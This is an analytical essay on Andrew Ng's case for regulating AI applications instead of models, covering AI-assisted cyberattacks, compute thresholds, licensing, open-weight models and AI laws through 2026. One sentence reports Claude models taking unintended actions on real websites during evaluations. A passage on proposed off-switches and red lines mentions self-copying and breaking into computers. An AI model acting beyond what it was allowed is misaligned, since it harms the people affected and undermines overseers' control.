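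Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. So far, this was close to what Ng had predicted.

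Later that month, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) explained that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap AI, including open models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

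That account supports Ng's forecast for organisations that maintain their systems. For those that don't, AI helps the attacker, because it can find in minutes a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

His exception for unequal opponents may therefore cover many cases. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), Horne linked about three quarters of more than 200 recent incidents affecting critical infrastructure to states, though that figure doesn't show how many involved AI. Criminals are also using the new tools, so a poorly defended organisation can be outmatched even when no state is involved. In an earlier assessment, summarised in Startups Magazine's *AI is set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*, the NCSC warned of a growing divide between organisations that have the resources to defend themselves and those that don't.

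David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a more direct reason to doubt Ng's claim, set out in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt may do them little harm. Defenders often have no clear measure of success, and a bad change can shut down the systems they are trying to protect. People therefore have to weigh each defensive action, which makes defence harder to automate.

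That argument applies less to proving properties of software before anyone uses it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had historically taken experts years. A separate program checks each proof, which gives defenders the clear measure of success that Chismon said they often lack. Claude also found and patched bugs.

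These proofs support Ng's prediction that AI can make software more secure, but their guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover particular test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of a computer. The libraries could still have other bugs, and the proofs would not help a bank that had left an old access key where an attacker could find it.

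Attackers' potential tools are improving too. On 1 December the agency published the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI. The test had no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies also reported that the NCSC wanted organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. Installing fixes that quickly will be difficult for flaws that developers have not yet fixed, including many of the thousands that Anthropic has reported.

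## Licensing, open models and the charge that fear serves large companies

Ng thinks AI becomes dangerous when people put it to a dangerous use, so he told the senators to regulate applications of AI and leave the technology alone. He described the technology, such as a model that engineers are still testing in a company's data centre, as "essentially a piece of math" with many possible uses. It becomes an application once engineers build it into a product with a particular purpose, like diagnosing disease. Lawmakers can then decide what they want from the product and what they want to prevent. For example, medical devices should be safe, and software that assesses loan applicants should not discriminate.

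### Motors and models

Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which might have 100 horsepower in an electric car or 2 in a powerful blender. He granted that the larger motor can do more damage, but said either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons instead of motors. He argued that small and large AI models can likewise give bad medical advice or generate disinformation, so size is a poor measure of risk.

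His target was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. They did not need permission to train or release it. Bengio called the order an important first step but noted that it imposed no controls. Bourgon thought it was unclear whether developers had to run any safety tests. If they only had to report the tests they chose to run, they would have a reason to run fewer.

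The motor analogy works well for a harm like bad medical advice. Patients need protection from a wrong diagnosis whatever the model's size, and a health regulator knows more about diagnosis than an AI regulator would. Small models can also be dangerous. Russell cited a system for discovering medicines that could easily be made to propose thousands of highly toxic compounds. The order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

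But Russell's example is also a problem for Ng's distinction. Software used for drug discovery, a respectable application, can also design poisons. Someone using a chatbot can switch from homework to hacking by typing a different request, without any engineer building a new product for a regulator to inspect. Rules on applications also work best on businesses that sell their products openly, and terrorists don't seek approval for their weapons.

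Unlike a larger motor, which does the same job with more force, a larger training run can give a model new abilities. Bengio pointed out that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, similar but larger systems could write software. Bourgon told the forum that the government couldn't reuse its approach of the past fifty years because of this generality.

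Ng's approach also places no requirements on developers until a product reaches users, which is too late if a model can do harm during testing. Anthropic's Claude models took some of their unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations.

Computation is still not a good measure of danger. Bengio defended it as a proxy because regulators often can't know what a system will be able to do before someone builds it. One objection, which Data Science Central reproduced and appears to credit to Ng, is that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", so the threshold will eventually catch small companies. If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. Better methods would also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so some dangerous models would fall below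 the threshold. Regulators would therefore have reason to raise the threshold as computation got cheaper and to lower it as methods improved, and Bengio accepted that they would have to keep adjusting it.

### What Ng wanted instead

Ng proposed judging an application by its purpose and reach. He argued that a chatbot with 100 million users can mislead far more people than a research project with 100, and that its owner can better afford to comply with complex rules. He compared this to workplace safety law, which is stricter for large employers than for small ones.

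He also wanted Congress to make large platforms share information with government agencies, academics and journalists. A bill before Congress, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have done something similar for social media. Ng wanted it to cover any company that delivers content to a large audience. He cited apps that simulate a boyfriend or girlfriend, which might manipulate users into falling in love and then profit from it. He thought that without such a law, the public might find out about this manipulation only by luck.

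Finally, he asked for funding so that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy could hire AI engineers, whose salaries are high. He wanted Congress to require these agencies to develop risk scenarios, estimate how likely each one is and filter out the unrealistic ones.

Reach is a sensible measure for disinformation or emotional manipulation, where the harm grows with the audience, but a poor one for bioweapons, because a single user could be enough. Funding for NIST was less divisive, and Bourgon also suggested giving it more money to study how to test for dangerous capabilities. But Ng wanted officials to establish which risks were real, while Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe.

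### What the worried guests wanted

Bengio wanted to put the burden of proof on developers so that they would spend more on safety research. He also wanted the government to be able to stop development, and a regulator to hold an off-switch. Russell proposed minimum "red lines" that would require developers to prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people.

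Bourgon wanted the government to keep a registry of advanced AI chips and an international alliance to confine the most powerful ones to a limited number of monitored computing clusters. Bourgon also suggested that, until a licensing office existed, the new AI Safety Institute could have the power to halt development in a national security emergency.

These proposals went much further than the October order, and Ng's fear for innovation is a more reasonable objection to them. No developer in 2023 understood a language model well enough to prove that it would never defame anyone, so Russell's rule would probably have kept every chatbot off the market until researchers made a breakthrough. Russell saw the pressure to do that research as an advantage.

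Open-weight models would have fared worst. Russell pointed out that, besides having fragile safeguards, they are freely available to people who want to misuse them. He cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States cost about $20 million and would now cost closer to $1,000. His remedy was to put shutdown code in every copy, but anyone able to remove the safeguards could probably delete that code too. If regulators required code that nobody could delete, they would in effect ban open release. Bengio raised the more basic objection that once copies are on countless machines, nobody can tell the government where they are or what people are doing with them.

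In his statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado compared open source to peer review, with thousands or millions of people looking for flaws. The comparison fits ordinary software better than AI models. A programmer can read code and spot a mistake, but the inside of a model is what Bourgon called "trillions of fractional numbers". Casado's argument about universities was stronger, since they can rarely afford to train large models and need open ones to study. He also warned that heavy regulation would give China the lead in AI.

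Bengio shared some of Casado's fear of concentrated power. He thought a single closed system far ahead of all others could leave democracy defenceless if an authoritarian government seized it. This was another reason he proposed non-profit labs, but he did not want to give everyone a copy of such a system.

### Who gains from fear?

Ng told the senators that large companies were hyping fear of AI to get licensing or burdensome reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He repeated his October accusations against non-profits and attention-seekers, but conceded that some people spreading the fear were sincere.

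Ng had made the charge against companies more bluntly in an interview with The Australian Financial Review in late October 2023, more than a month before the forum. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) reports him saying that companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

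The replies also came before the forum. Hinton wrote that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which he said did not fit the "conspiracy theory". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up AI research and protect their business. Elon Musk commented that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not "some startup in a garage".

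Hinton's departure is good evidence that he is sincere, but companies could still be using his warnings, and LeCun's answer allows for both. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, LeCun also said that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though he thought they were wrong. He had an interest of his own, since Meta was releasing open models. Musk's point is about where to set the threshold for regulation. A rule that covers only billion-dollar clusters would spare start-ups for now, although it would still affect those that build on open models from large companies.

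Some evidence supports Ng's charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in May 2023 for an AI agency and mandatory licensing, according to UTS (2023). He also signed that month's extinction statement. But The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, found in late 2024 that most heads of the biggest technology companies played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman had become more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but by late 2023 he no longer thought everyone would die.

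The charge that fear of extinction serves large companies is weaker when made against "Big Tech" as a whole than against companies that sell access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone and Meta gave its models away, so neither had much to gain from restrictions on open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sold access to closed models, and their leaders had all warned of extinction. They might have given those warnings out of self-interest, or their fear of AI might also have made them reluctant to give their models away.

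A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If Altman profits from fear, senators should look harder at the licensing rules he proposes. They can't judge from his profit whether an advanced AI would obey its developers. The same applies to Ng and his own business interests.

### What became law

The forums produced no law directly. In *2023's most pleasant surprise*, Lazzaro (2023) reported that the nine sessions had heard from 165 guests and that Schumer was promising a comprehensive bipartisan bill. Instead, in May 2024, he and his three colleagues published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-military spending on AI.

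California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Ng campaigned against it, arguing that it regulated technology instead of applications. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed it, as The Obsolete Newsletter noted. Their opposition doesn't fit well with the idea that large companies wanted such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons similar to Ng's. He wrote that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than on whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

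President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Other compute thresholds survived.

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
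| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties began August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | Took effect January 2026 |

None of these is a licensing law. SB 53 also reflects some of Ng's thinking, since its revenue test puts the heaviest duties on large companies. The EU law regulates risky applications as well as powerful models. Constantin pointed out that its list of systemic risks includes misuse, which Ng takes seriously, and loss of control, which he calls science fiction.

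In March 2026, Ng backed a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he argued that one bad law in one state could hold AI back across the whole country. He still supported limits on harmful applications, but the letter did not repeat his 2023 call for mandatory transparency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the proposal would also shield developers from some lawsuits and create no new regulator, and that a lack of consensus threatened its chances in Congress.

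### Licensing without a licence

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. This was the nearest thing to the licensing that Ng feared, although the administration had promised not to introduce licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted that the order ruled out mandatory licensing but created a government benchmark that a licensing system would need.

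Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a wider release, Conner wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress.

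If Anthropic had hoped that government control would protect it from competitors, this was a poor result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and the law professor Rozenshtein described the export letter as "standardless". Conner worried that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. That would also be regulatory capture, but the winner would be the company with the best political connections, whatever its size.

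These events are a weak test of Ng's prediction that such rules would crush innovation. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and SB 1047 never took effect. The delays of 2026 lasted two or three weeks and affected two of the richest AI companies, so they don't show what a similar one would do to a start-up. It is equally hard to tell whether anyone is safer, because the administration has not published its framework. Outsiders can't check which dangers officials looked for or whether developers fixed them.

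### The fight over open models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic. As Washington considered its response, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it. A few days later, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) counted OpenAI among the companies urging restraint. It also quoted the head of a start-up association, who called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". That forecast comes from an interested party, but it is plausible for companies whose products run on these models.

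Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, but he wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every model, open or closed. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, relayed a report that both OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls. The effect of Amodei's proposal on open models would depend on the test. If a model passes because its safeguards work, an open-weight version might fail, since users can remove them. A testing rule could then keep the most capable open models off the market without formally banning them.

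American law may not be able to do much about open-weight models. Thorlin (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. Khawam (2026) noted in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A rule that stopped American companies from releasing such models would not remove Chinese models that people had already downloaded.

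Ng and Hinton discussed the subject at a conference in Las Vegas that August. Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng accused leading labs of spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher on the same panel, thought open versus closed was a false choice. She pointed out that nuclear physicists publish their research openly while governments tightly control uranium.

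Hinton was also suspicious of the companies, but he thought they were trying to avoid regulation. Every industry would like to, he said, and this one had spent a lot of money persuading people that AI development is the accelerator and regulation is the brakes. He thought regulation was more like the steering wheel. Ng and Hinton accused the industry of lobbying in opposite directions, but both could be right if the leading labs want strict rules for open models and light ones for themselves.
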